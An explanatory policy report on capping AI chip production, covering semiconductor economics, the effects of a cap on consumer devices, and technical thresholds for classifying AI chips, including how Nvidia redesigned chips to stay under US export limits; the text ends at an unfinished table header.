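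Sharing also makes monitoring easier. On a large shared machine, a program called a scheduler already records who ran each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. An inspector could look for the few jobs that used thousands of chips for weeks and ignore the rest. Checking hundreds of separate university clusters would take far more work. Dividing and policing a scientific quota would still require separate rules.

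Shared access suits large simulations, which researchers already send to supercomputers and wait for. It also suits people who only need to use a trained model. Argonne runs a service that lets researchers send requests to language models and scientific AI models on its machines, so they don't need their own chips.

But a government-owned machine may not be open to ordinary academics. Oak Ridge reserves half of Lux's time for the Genesis Mission and sells the other half, some of which AMD uses. An outside partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. Each node has eight accelerators, so this is 1.4 million chip-hours, or 700 times what the 2,000-hour project needs. The paid half has room for at most five such partners at a time. A single professor could not buy the minimum, though a group of universities could.

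Some research needs a computer on site. A robot can't always wait for a response from a distant machine, and students learn by running many small tests that fail. Researchers who study the chips themselves may need to change settings that no shared centre would let them change. Confidential data can also rule out using a shared machine. In late 2026, Oak Ridge was still planning the extra security controls that would let its Lux system handle protected health information, so a hospital's research group would have needed another machine.

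## Would ordinary chips improve more slowly without AI spending?

Ordinary chips would probably improve more slowly without AI spending, but the difference would be small before about 2030, because TSMC is already far along in developing the process nodes it plans to introduce by then. A cap would remove many of the customers behind TSMC's growth, and new factories cost tens of billions of dollars. But phone sales funded several generations of chips before AI companies became large customers, and phone companies spend more at TSMC now than they did then. A more immediate danger is that memory makers expecting a cap would stop building the plants that should end the current memory shortage.

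### Who pays for new factories?

TSMC reports its revenue by use. Its "high-performance computing" category includes PC and server processors and networking chips as well as AI accelerators. The table draws mainly on TSMC's *Q4 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2020) and *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 2026 revenue figures are estimates that apply the third quarter's shares to the total implied by the 44 per cent growth TSMC forecast in October, as 张 reports.

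| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35bn | $90bn | $122bn | about $176bn |
| Phones | 49% ($17bn) | 35% ($31bn) | 29% ($35bn) | 21% ($37bn) |
| High-performance computing | 30% ($10bn) | 51% ($46bn) | 58% ($71bn) | 68% ($120bn) |
| Spending on factories and equipment | $14.9bn | $29.8bn | $40.9bn | $60bn to $64bn |

TSMC said AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $22 billion, well below what phones brought in. But it expected accelerator revenue to grow by more than 50 per cent a year until 2029 and total revenue by about 25 per cent a year. At those rates, accelerators would provide nearly half of its revenue in 2029. TSMC builds factories for the sales it expects in later years, so AI affects new construction more than current revenue.

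Memory makers have gone further by signing up customers before building. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK hynix has five-year agreements with 14 large customers, backed by deposits. The company plans to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, partly on its first factory at Yongin in South Korea. Micron planned in December 2025 to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, up from $13.8 billion the year before.

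SK hynix has enough cash to build these plants without AI companies' deposits. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company's operating margin reached 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and that it plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for the year. A cap would therefore slow construction mainly by removing future customers.

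### How phones pay for a new node

A new node loses money or earns little at first, because a foundry such as TSMC has paid for years of research and a factory full of new machines, and many of the first chips are faulty. The foundry needs a customer that will order large numbers of chips at a high price. As engineers find the causes of the faults, costs fall and other customers join. Once the foundry has written off the cost of the machines, the same factory can make cheaper chips for many more years.

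Apple has usually been this customer because it sells tens of millions of expensive phones soon after each launch. Phone processors are also small, which helps when a new production line has many defects. If the line leaves an average of one defect in every five square centimetres of silicon, a processor of one square centimetre has an 82 per cent chance of being free of defects, while an accelerator die of eight square centimetres has a 20 per cent chance. Accelerator designers can switch off some faulty parts of a die and sell it with the rest working, but they still have good reason to wait until defects are less common.

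Phones still get new chip manufacturing processes early. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has a 2-nanometre processor, according to 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*. Apple put a 3-nanometre processor in a phone in 2023, about three years before Nvidia used that process for its Rubin AI chips.

AI customers matter more after a node's launch, when the chipmaker has to earn back what it spent on the node. TSMC's 3-nanometre node began production in late 2022, but TSMC did not expect the node's profit margin to reach the company's average until 2026, the year the main AI accelerators moved to it. AI chips are also adopting new nodes sooner after phones do, as AMD's use of the 2-nanometre node shows. Under a product cap, Apple's orders could still launch a node, but TSMC would have fewer large orders afterwards.

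### How a cap could slow progress

If TSMC loses customers and makes half as many wafers, it eventually needs about half as many factories, so the factory cost of each wafer need not rise much. But research on a new node costs about the same however many wafers TSMC sells, so fewer customers would have to share that cost.

TSMC reported that its operating expenses, mostly research, were 7.8 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If a cap halved its revenue and these expenses stayed the same, the remaining customers would have to pay about 8 per cent more to cover them. That would add about $3 to the cost of a phone processor that uses $40 of wafer. The increase could be larger, because ASML and other equipment makers would also have to spread their research costs over fewer sales. Even twice the increase would be small compared with the effect of memory prices on phones in 2026.

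Delays to new nodes are a bigger concern than price. TSMC might decide that launching one every three years was no longer worthwhile, especially as chipmaking machines are becoming more expensive. It said in January 2026 that 2-nanometre capacity cost substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, and that its next major node, A14, would cost even more. DIGITIMES suggested that designers of consumer processors might struggle to keep up.

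New nodes also bring smaller improvements than they used to. TSMC's 5-nanometre node fitted 80 per cent more logic circuits into the same area than its 7-nanometre node. Across a typical chip, A14 should fit nearly 20 per cent more circuits into the same area than the 2-nanometre node. These figures aren't quite comparable, because logic shrinks more easily than other parts of a chip, but that explains only part of the difference. If an A14 wafer cost 30 per cent more and held 20 per cent more circuits, each circuit would cost about 8 per cent more than before. Phone makers would then be paying for speed and lower power use, because a smaller chip would no longer save them money.

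TSMC's A14 process should make chips 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power, or cut their power use by 25 to 30 per cent at the same speed. A two-year delay would make phone buyers wait that much longer for the improvement. But TSMC plans to start full production of A14 in 2028, and developing and introducing such a process takes five to seven years. A cap in 2027 would come after most of the research, so TSMC would probably finish A14 but build less capacity for it. Technology planned for after 2030 is more vulnerable to delay. TSMC intends to adopt the next generation of EUV machines, known as High-NA, in 2030, and it could easily put that off if it expected fewer customers.

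A product cap might hurt TSMC's competitors more than TSMC. Samsung and Intel hope to win customers that can't get enough wafers from TSMC, and the cap would leave fewer such customers. GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7-nanometre node in 2018 because it didn't expect enough customers to justify the cost. If Samsung or Intel did the same, phone and PC companies would have less protection against high prices at TSMC.

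Some proposals would slow progress directly. The MIRI draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips, and phone chips are made on the same nodes. If governments applied that rule broadly, phones could be stuck with existing nodes even if Apple were willing to pay for new ones.

### Could phones and PCs pay for progress again?

Ordinary chips improved without heavy AI spending before 2022. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre node in 2018, its 5-nanometre node in 2020 and its 3-nanometre node in late 2022, and phones were its largest market for most of that time. In 2019 it raised its planned spending for the year by $4 billion to prepare for 5G phones and other new products, even though world chip sales fell 12 per cent that year, according to TSMC.

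The AI boom has not made new nodes arrive faster. TSMC began full production of its 2-nanometre node in late 2025, three years after its 3-nanometre node, and its A14 node is due about three years after that. The interval between nodes has grown from about two years to three, while TSMC's annual spending has quadrupled. Most of the extra money has gone into adding capacity. Without AI the interval might have grown even longer, but physics and engineering seem to limit progress more than money does.

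TSMC would also keep a large business under a product cap. Its sales of everything except AI accelerators came to about $100 billion in 2025, nearly three times its total revenue in 2019. If TSMC invested a third of that, the same share of revenue as it invested in 2025, it would invest about $33 billion a year, slightly more than in 2023 or 2024, when it was completing its 2-nanometre technology. This estimate is a little high, because some of the $100 billion came from ordinary processors and networking chips for AI data centres.

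For several years, phone makers could also use factories built for AI. Phones need about 437,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips in 2026, and TSMC's existing lines can make nearly two million a year, so phone makers wouldn't need new 3-nanometre factories even if their sales grew strongly. Investors would lose money on the unused capacity, but phone buyers would benefit if TSMC sold it cheaply.

The phone market is the weak point in this argument. In 2019 TSMC expected 5G to make people buy new phones with more silicon in them. In 2026 phone shipments are falling. Cheaper memory under a product cap would help phone sales, but a saturated market gives TSMC less reason to build than a growing one. Phones and PCs would most likely still get new nodes, but less often, and TSMC would build fewer factories.

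### Have phones and laptops stopped improving?

David Krueger supports dismantling advanced chip production partly because, he claims, phones and laptops have improved so little recently that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would mainly deprive consumers of AI itself. The claim that these devices have barely improved is easier to defend for the last few years than for the whole decade.

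The table compares Apple's standard phones, using its own figures for battery life and its advertised US prices.

| | iPhone 7 (2016) | iPhone 13 (2021) | iPhone 17 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $649 | $799 | $799 |
| Storage at that price | 32 GB | 128 GB | 256 GB |
| Working memory | 2 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Video playback | 13 hours | 19 hours | 30 hours |

After inflation, the iPhone 17 cost about 8 per cent less than the iPhone 7 and had eight times the storage. Its battery lasts more than twice as long, mostly because the battery is bigger. Playback time for a given battery capacity rose by only about a fifth, although the newer phone also has a much larger screen to light.

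On the Geekbench 6 single-core test, the iPhone XS of 2018 scores about 1,300, the iPhone 13 of 2021 about 2,250 and the iPhone 17 of 2025 about 3,700. Speed therefore grew by about 20 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021 and 13 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. Part of this growth came from Apple's chip designs, so these figures overstate what new manufacturing nodes contributed.

Many people wouldn't notice that difference when sending messages or watching videos. Apple's 2025 software still ran on the iPhone 11, which was then six years old. This supports Krueger's view that recent improvements matter little for everyday use. But Apple's main software releases stopped supporting the iPhone 7 in 2022, and many current apps would not run on it, so ordinary users would lose much more than AI by going back a full decade.

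Laptops show a similar pattern. Apple's 2025 MacBook Air was about 60 per cent faster than the late-2020 model and had twice the memory at the same $999 price, but Apple claimed the same 15 hours of web browsing for both. The larger improvement came in 2020, when Apple replaced Intel's processor with one derived from its phone chips and made on TSMC's 5-nanometre node. The last Intel model had lasted 11 hours. Laptop users benefited from a node that phone sales had helped pay for, and they would lose that benefit if governments closed the factories as well as stopping AI chip production.

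Stopping improvement would be much less painful than reversing it. Under a product cap, people would keep today's phones and laptops and wait longer for better ones. Krueger's argument works well for a product cap but poorly for closing TSMC and relying on older factories.

### What if chipmakers expected a cap?

Companies could change their plans as soon as a cap seemed likely. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, and analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. But chief executive C.C. Wei said in July that the schedule for its $265 billion investment in Arizona would depend on the market. SK hynix also builds basic infrastructure early, then invests in stages as it secures demand from customers, according to Edaily's report on its October earnings call. A company could therefore leave a finished building empty and cancel its orders for machines.

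The last downturn suggests that memory makers would react faster than TSMC. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2023 was 14.6 per cent lower in dollars than a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *TSMC Q3 Earnings Fall*. It cut investment by roughly a sixth, from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023. SK hynix announced in October 2022, months after memory demand weakened, that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron cut its investment by about 40 per cent, while Samsung kept its roughly level. Such cuts can leave the industry short of capacity long after demand recovers.

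Cancelled plants would do the most harm between the announcement of a cap and its start. Suppose memory makers process 100 DRAM wafers, half for AI and half for everyone else, and plan to expand to 120 within two years. If AI demand grew to 60, other buyers would also get 60. Now suppose a government announces a cap that starts in two years. Memory makers cancel half of their expansion, so they reach only 110, and AI companies buy 70 to stock up. Other buyers are left with 40. If the cap then cuts AI purchases to 30, other buyers get 80. That is less than the 90 they would have had if memory makers had finished the plants, but more than the 50 they had before the announcement.

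This is an argument against giving long notice of a cap, although notice would also give TSMC time to find new customers for its wafers. Governments could ease this tradeoff by limiting AI purchases during the notice period, or by promising to buy ordinary memory from plants that companies would otherwise cancel. Companies are less likely to cancel plants close to completion in any case, because they have little to gain by stopping once they have installed most of the machines. The Institute for Progress expected new SK hynix and Micron plants to begin mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

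Long-term contracts might also keep construction going. Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that such agreements are, for now, replacing the industry's usual cycle of booms and slumps. SK hynix's agreements set a price range and require deposits, so customers can't easily withdraw when demand weakens. But the agreements haven't been tested against a government ban, which might release both sides from their obligations. SK hynix considers its DRAM and HBM capacity effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes demand it is still negotiating, and those customers could withdraw more easily.

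Consumers would fare worst if companies expected a cap that governments never introduced, or if a cap collapsed after a few years. Memory makers would have cancelled new plants, AI companies could buy as much memory as before, and phone and PC makers would have to compete with them for even less of it.

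## Which technical measures could separate civilian chips from AI chips?

No single measurement cleanly separates civilian chips from AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes closest today, because the best accelerators have it and phones, laptops and gaming cards don't. But many supercomputer chips also have it, and some AI chips work without it. A threshold for arithmetic speed would cover most AI chips that lack HBM, but also the fastest gaming cards. US export controls therefore combine two measures of speed with a test of which market the chip was designed for. A product cap could use the same kind of definition.

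### Total processing performance

The main US measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency that runs US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip can use several number formats, its highest score counts. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

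Regulators add up the scores of all the processing units on a chip. The AI unit in Apple's A18 Pro phone processor does 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 280 (35 × 8), and the graphics cores add about 70. In AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a laptop chip, the graphics cores score about 950, the AI unit 400 and the ordinary processor cores about 130. The other three chips in the table get nearly all of their score from 16-bit matrix arithmetic: 420 × 16 for the RTX 5090 in its faster mode, 990 × 16 for the H100 and 980 × 16 for the MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer.

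| | A18 Pro (phone) | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (laptop) | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (AI) | MI300A (supercomputer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 350 | 1,480 | 6,700 | 15,840 | 15,680 |
| Performance density | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 19.5 | about 7 |
| Memory | 8 GB | up to 128 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.06 TB/s | 0.26 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| HBM | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
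| Maximum power | roughly 10 W | 120 W | 575 W | 700 W | 760 W |

The scores come from the makers' specifications, with estimates for the phone's graphics cores and for some die sizes.

TPP separates the phone and the laptop from the H100 by a wide margin, but a limit of 4,800 also covers the RTX 5090. That card has a higher TPP than the accelerator in Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022, whose accelerator scores about 6,100. The limit can also cover chips that are poor at AI, because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length. A chip that does 75 trillion FP64 operations a second scores 4,800 however slow it is at low precision.

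TPP is also a theoretical maximum. Large training runs typically achieve 35 to 50 per cent of it, and less with poor software, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently in practice.

### Performance density

The second US measure divides TPP by the area of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the upright kind that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds, which date from 2023. A chip that meets any row of the table is on the control list unless the exemption for chips not intended for data centres applies.

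| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

In November 2026 the US government extended its licence requirements to more countries and to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, lists no change to these thresholds among the main changes.

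A density limit also covers small, efficient AI chips. If a designer divided an H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19.5. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card for running AI models, has a TPP of about 1,940 but a density of 6.6, so it falls in the stricter category.

Density is a poor measure on its own. The phone processor is as dense as the laptop chip, so a density limit needs a minimum TPP to exclude phones. The MI300A is more than twice as fast as the RTX 5090 but less dense, because it includes large dies that mostly move data. Older AI chips can also fall outside all four rows, as Nvidia's V100 does with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. OpenAI used the V100 to train GPT-3.

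### Memory size and bandwidth

Memory size shows how large a model a chip can hold, but it is a very poor way to identify AI chips because memory has many other uses. The AMD laptop chip can have more memory than an H100, and an ordinary server processor may have several terabytes.

Bandwidth works better, because ordinary programs rarely need to read memory as fast as AI models do. A limit of 2.5 terabytes a second would exempt the phone, the laptop and the gaming card but catch the H100. It would also catch the MI300A, which has fast memory because many scientific programs need it. But it would miss AI chips with slower memory, such as Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card for AI that reads only 0.9 terabytes a second, half as fast as the RTX 5090.

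US export rules already use bandwidth, along with TPP, to separate the H200 from newer accelerators, though not to separate AI chips from civilian ones. The January 2026 rule that opened H200 exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. These limits closely fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example of an eligible chip, has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

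An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. Inspectors enforcing a cap could use the same tests instead of relying on the designer's specifications.

### Presence of HBM

HBM is easier to check than bandwidth, because an inspector can see the stacks beside the processor and trace them to one of three manufacturers. The US rules define HBM as DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so that a manufacturer can't escape the controls by renaming it. Each stack in an H200 delivers about 7, and the graphics memory in an RTX 5090 delivers about 0.7, which leaves a wide gap in which to set the threshold.

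A rule that restricts only chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would exempt nearly all current consumer devices, but it would restrict some scientific processors. The processors in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, for example, have HBM although they are not accelerators. Some network equipment also uses HBM. AMD sold a gaming card with HBM, the Radeon VII, in 2019.

Several kinds of AI chip would pass a test based on HBM. The L4 and L40S use ordinary graphics memory, as does the Rubin CPX, an accelerator that Nvidia announced in 2025. Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor, so their chips don't need HBM. Groq's chip can read this memory at 150 terabytes a second, nearly twenty times the bandwidth of a B200. The US bandwidth limit would not catch it either, because that limit counts only DRAM. A TPP limit would catch it, since Groq's first chip scores about 6,000.

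A cap based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would give designers a strong reason to develop more AI chips without it. So although HBM is a good sign that a chip belongs under the cap, its absence is weak evidence that a chip should be exempt.

### Speed of links between chips

Fast links between chips let thousands of them train one model together, so link speed is a good measure of what a chip could add to a large training run. The H100's links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the RTX 5090's. The first US controls on AI chips, in 2022, applied only to chips with fast links. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that condition a year later, after designers had slowed the links on chips for China.

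A limit on link speed would also cover equipment that has little to do with AI arithmetic. A server processor with 128 lanes of PCI Express 5, the standard connection for cards and drives, can move about 1,000 gigabytes a second, more than an H100's links. A large network switch moves far more. The limit could also miss some chips used for AI, because a chip can run a finished model without fast links if the model fits in its memory.

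A measure of link speed also depends on which connections it counts. The January 2026 rule counts all of a chip's inputs and outputs but excludes connections inside the package, so two dies in one package can exchange data at any speed without raising the measured link speed. The rule requires exporters to report link speed but does not limit it.

### Ratio of FP64 to low-precision speed

The ratio of FP64 speed to 16-bit speed could identify chips for science. It is 25 per cent in Frontier's accelerators, 13 per cent in the MI300A, 7 per cent in the H100 and 2 per cent in the B200. A laboratory might therefore ask for an exemption for any chip with a ratio above 10 per cent.

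The MI300A would qualify for an exemption even though it is an excellent AI chip, so the exemption would also need a ceiling on low-precision speed. If that ceiling were 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, equal to a TPP of 4,800, none of the accelerators in the four largest American and European supercomputers would qualify.

A low FP64 ratio does not help identify AI chips. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a ratio of about 0.4 per cent, lower than that of the B200, an AI chip, because games hardly use FP64. Phones and laptops also have little need for it.

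### Power and cooling

Power use separates battery-powered devices from large accelerators very well, because no phone could supply the 700 watts an H100 uses and few laptops could get rid of the heat. But gaming cards use nearly as much power as an H100, some server processors use 500 watts, and the L4 accelerator uses only 72 watts, less than the AMD laptop chip.

Cooling is even easier to change. Data-centre cards such as the L4 have no fans, because the server blows air through them, while gaming cards usually have two or three. IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops reshaping gaming cards to fit data centres. Liquid cooling is common in both supercomputers and expensive gaming PCs.

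Monitoring power use is more useful for finding large clusters than for classifying chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Simulations on the supercomputer El Capitan can use about 200 times as much. Ansari concludes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation, and found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

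### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The US rules treat gaming cards mainly according to their intended market. A chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Without this exemption, the RTX 5080 and even the mid-range RTX 5070 would need licences, because their TPPs are about 3,600 and 2,000 and both have densities above 7. Faster gaming cards, such as the RTX 5090, are on the control list but can qualify for a special exception. The exporter has to send the Bureau of Industry and Security the card's TPP, its density and a data sheet or similar document showing its intended market.

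The test can give different results for identical silicon. Nvidia uses the same processor die in the L4 and in a gaming card, the RTX 4070. The two have almost the same TPP and density, yet only the L4 needs a licence. This makes sense if data centres buy L4s and gamers buy RTX 4070s, but a product cap would give AI companies a reason to buy both.

It is hard to find a technical test that could replace the marketing test. The L40S, a data-centre card, has a TPP of about 5,900, so any TPP limit low enough to catch it would also catch the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Limits on memory speed, link speed or power use would have the same problem, because the RTX 5090 exceeds the L40S on all three. A limit on memory size could separate the two cards, since the L40S has 48 gigabytes and the RTX 5090 has 32, but it would also catch some laptops. IAPS recommends keeping the marketing test for now, because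 it knows of no technical classification that designers couldn't get around. It wants regulators to replace the test eventually, and chip companies to make gaming cards more clearly different from data-centre ones.

A foundry also can't tell from a wafer how the designer will market the chips. Since 2025, US rules have required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is evidence otherwise. An approved designer can certify the chip's scores. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company can work out the number of transistors, usually by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre. The chip passes if the packaged product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

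This would suit a production cap, since inspectors could do the calculation at the factory. But a transistor count is a poor guide to what the transistors do. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion and its basic M4 laptop chip 28 billion, so both would pass. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip has 92 billion, more than an H100, and would depend on the designer's certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

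### Which consumer devices would MIRI's treaty cover?

MIRI's two signs of an AI chip are large HBM capacity and specialised matrix circuits, according to notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. HBM works well as a sign for most of the chips discussed here. The matrix circuits are less helpful, because Nvidia has put them in gaming cards since 2018 and many new phones and laptops have them too. Regulators would have to measure how fast these circuits are, as TPP does.

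The treaty's definition is broader than those two features. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It lists graphics processors and neural processing units (the AI circuits in phones and laptops) as examples of AI chips. A phone processor would probably still fall outside the definition because its main purpose isn't AI, but a gaming card is harder to classify.

In the online discussion mentioned earlier, a critic objected that MIRI's material compared the H100 with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in PCs. The critic thought it should have used consumer graphics cards, because a ban would affect those first. One of the treaty's drafters, who was willing to lose top gaming cards but not laptops, agreed that graphics cards would be affected first and conceded that the H100 is probably less than ten times as good as the top consumer cards. The drafter estimated that some desktop cards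 sold for AI are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. The drafter had only weak views on exactly what should count as an AI chip.

The drafter still defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how much the treaty would burden the public. They guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better at AI than most laptops.

The TPP scores support the concession. The H100 scores 2.4 times as high as the RTX 5090, 11 times as high as the AMD laptop chip and 45 times as high as the phone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the treaty puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the performance of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits powerful gaming cards but is too low for most PCs. The H100 scores about 13 times as high as even the RTX 5060, a popular mid-range card.

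The H100 and the RTX 5080 are close in speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 and 56 trillion operations a second, but the H100 is more than four times as fast on the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Another participant thought the two chips were about equally fast and differed mainly in memory, then partly withdrew the claim. A regulator who compared chips by their 32-bit speed could make the same mistake.

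The US limit of 4,800 works for now if policymakers are willing to lose top gaming cards but want to keep every laptop. The fastest gaming laptops, which use a mobile version of the RTX 5090, score about 3,650. A limit of 1,600 without a marketing test would cover them, and a slightly faster version of the AMD laptop chip would also reach that limit.

### Why a line drawn today would age

That gap may last for only one more generation of gaming laptops. Nvidia's best laptop graphics chip scored about 2,740 in 2023 and 3,650 in 2025, and another increase of a third would take it past 4,800. Desktop cards have already passed that level. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI accelerator of 2020, scores just under 5,000, and the RTX 4090 gaming card overtook it in 2022.

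Phones started much further below the line but have improved faster. The AI unit in Apple's phone processors went from 0.6 trillion operations a second in 2017 to 35 trillion in 2024. Manufacturers want phones and laptops to run AI models without sending private data to a data centre, so they keep adding matrix circuits and faster memory. In 2025, Apple began adding matrix circuits to the graphics cores of its chips, which already had a separate AI unit.

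A lower US category, with much lighter restrictions, covers chips that do at least 8 trillion operations a second or have links of at least 150 gigabytes a second. The iPhone 12 already exceeded the first figure in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept that figure and dealt with phones by making the category eligible, in 2023, for a licence exception for consumer communication devices.

The transistor limits rise over time to allow for this, but they may rise too slowly. They increase from 30 billion in 2025 to 40 billion in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year. Apple's phone processors went from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, or 17 per cent a year. At that pace, they would pass 40 billion in 2028.

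Regulators could raise a TPP limit faster, but exempt chips would then become more useful for AI. Between 2018 and 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew by about 24 per cent a year. If the limit of 4,800 rose at the same rate, it would reach about 14,000 after five years, and an exempt laptop could then be nearly as fast as an H100.

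## How have chip designers responded to performance thresholds?

Under US export controls, designers have met new thresholds within weeks or months, usually by weakening an existing chip only as much as necessary. The US government has changed its limits on AI chips for China several times since 2022. Nvidia released new versions of its chips after most of these changes, and the government usually took longer to respond than Nvidia had taken to adapt.

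### October 2022: a limit on link speed

The first rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if its links to chips other than memory carried at least 600 gigabytes a second and it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP. These limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to get below only one of the thresholds. Its A800 had the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the A100, but its links carried 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia confirmed the chip about a month after the rule came out. It had already started production, because the government had described similar limits in a letter to the company in August. The rule also covered chips that users could program to reach the higher link speed,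 so a software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

In March 2023 Nvidia released the H800, a version of the H100 with chip-to-chip links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It kept the H100's full 16-bit speed but lost nearly all its 64-bit (FP64) speed, so the cuts affected scientists more than AI companies.

Engineers can partly compensate for slower links by sending less data between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

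Chinese designers adapted too. Biren, which relied on TSMC to make its BR100 accelerator, reportedly lowered the chip's advertised link speed from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second.

The US government took a year to close the gap. In the meantime, Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips.

### October 2023: a limit on arithmetic

In its second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It removed link speed from the test and added performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes these changes as a response to workarounds. The A800 and H800 scored as high as the chips they were based on, so both now needed a licence.

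The bureau set 17 November as the start date, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its data-centre chips applied at once. The bureau had reason to avoid long notice, since it argued in the new rule that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in early 2024. It had a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia also planned a smaller card, the L2, with a density of 5.2. The density limits applied only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, and the L2's TPP was 1,544.

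The H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so matching one H100 in training would take about seven H20s. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 4 terabytes a second, about a fifth more than the H100, and kept the H100's full link speed. The H20 could therefore be faster than the H100 when running a trained model for a single user. That speed became more important after the rule was written, as companies introduced models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

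In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the threshold and it could still be used for AI, she would control it the very next day. The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, sixteen months later, when it cited the chip's memory bandwidth and link speed. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would allow sales after all.

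### Gaming cards for China

Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, too high for the 2023 rule's exemption for gaming cards. Nvidia released a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, in December 2023, about ten weeks after the rule came out. It could instead have sought the special exception for faster cards, which would have meant waiting up to 25 days for an answer.

Two later cards followed the same pattern. The RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, had the RTX 5090's full gaming hardware and memory but less AI speed. In April 2025, the government reportedly began requiring licences for chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The RTX 5090 D exceeded that threshold, so in August Nvidia released a second version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less bandwidth.

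| Chip | Limit it had to stay below | Its figure | What it kept from the original |
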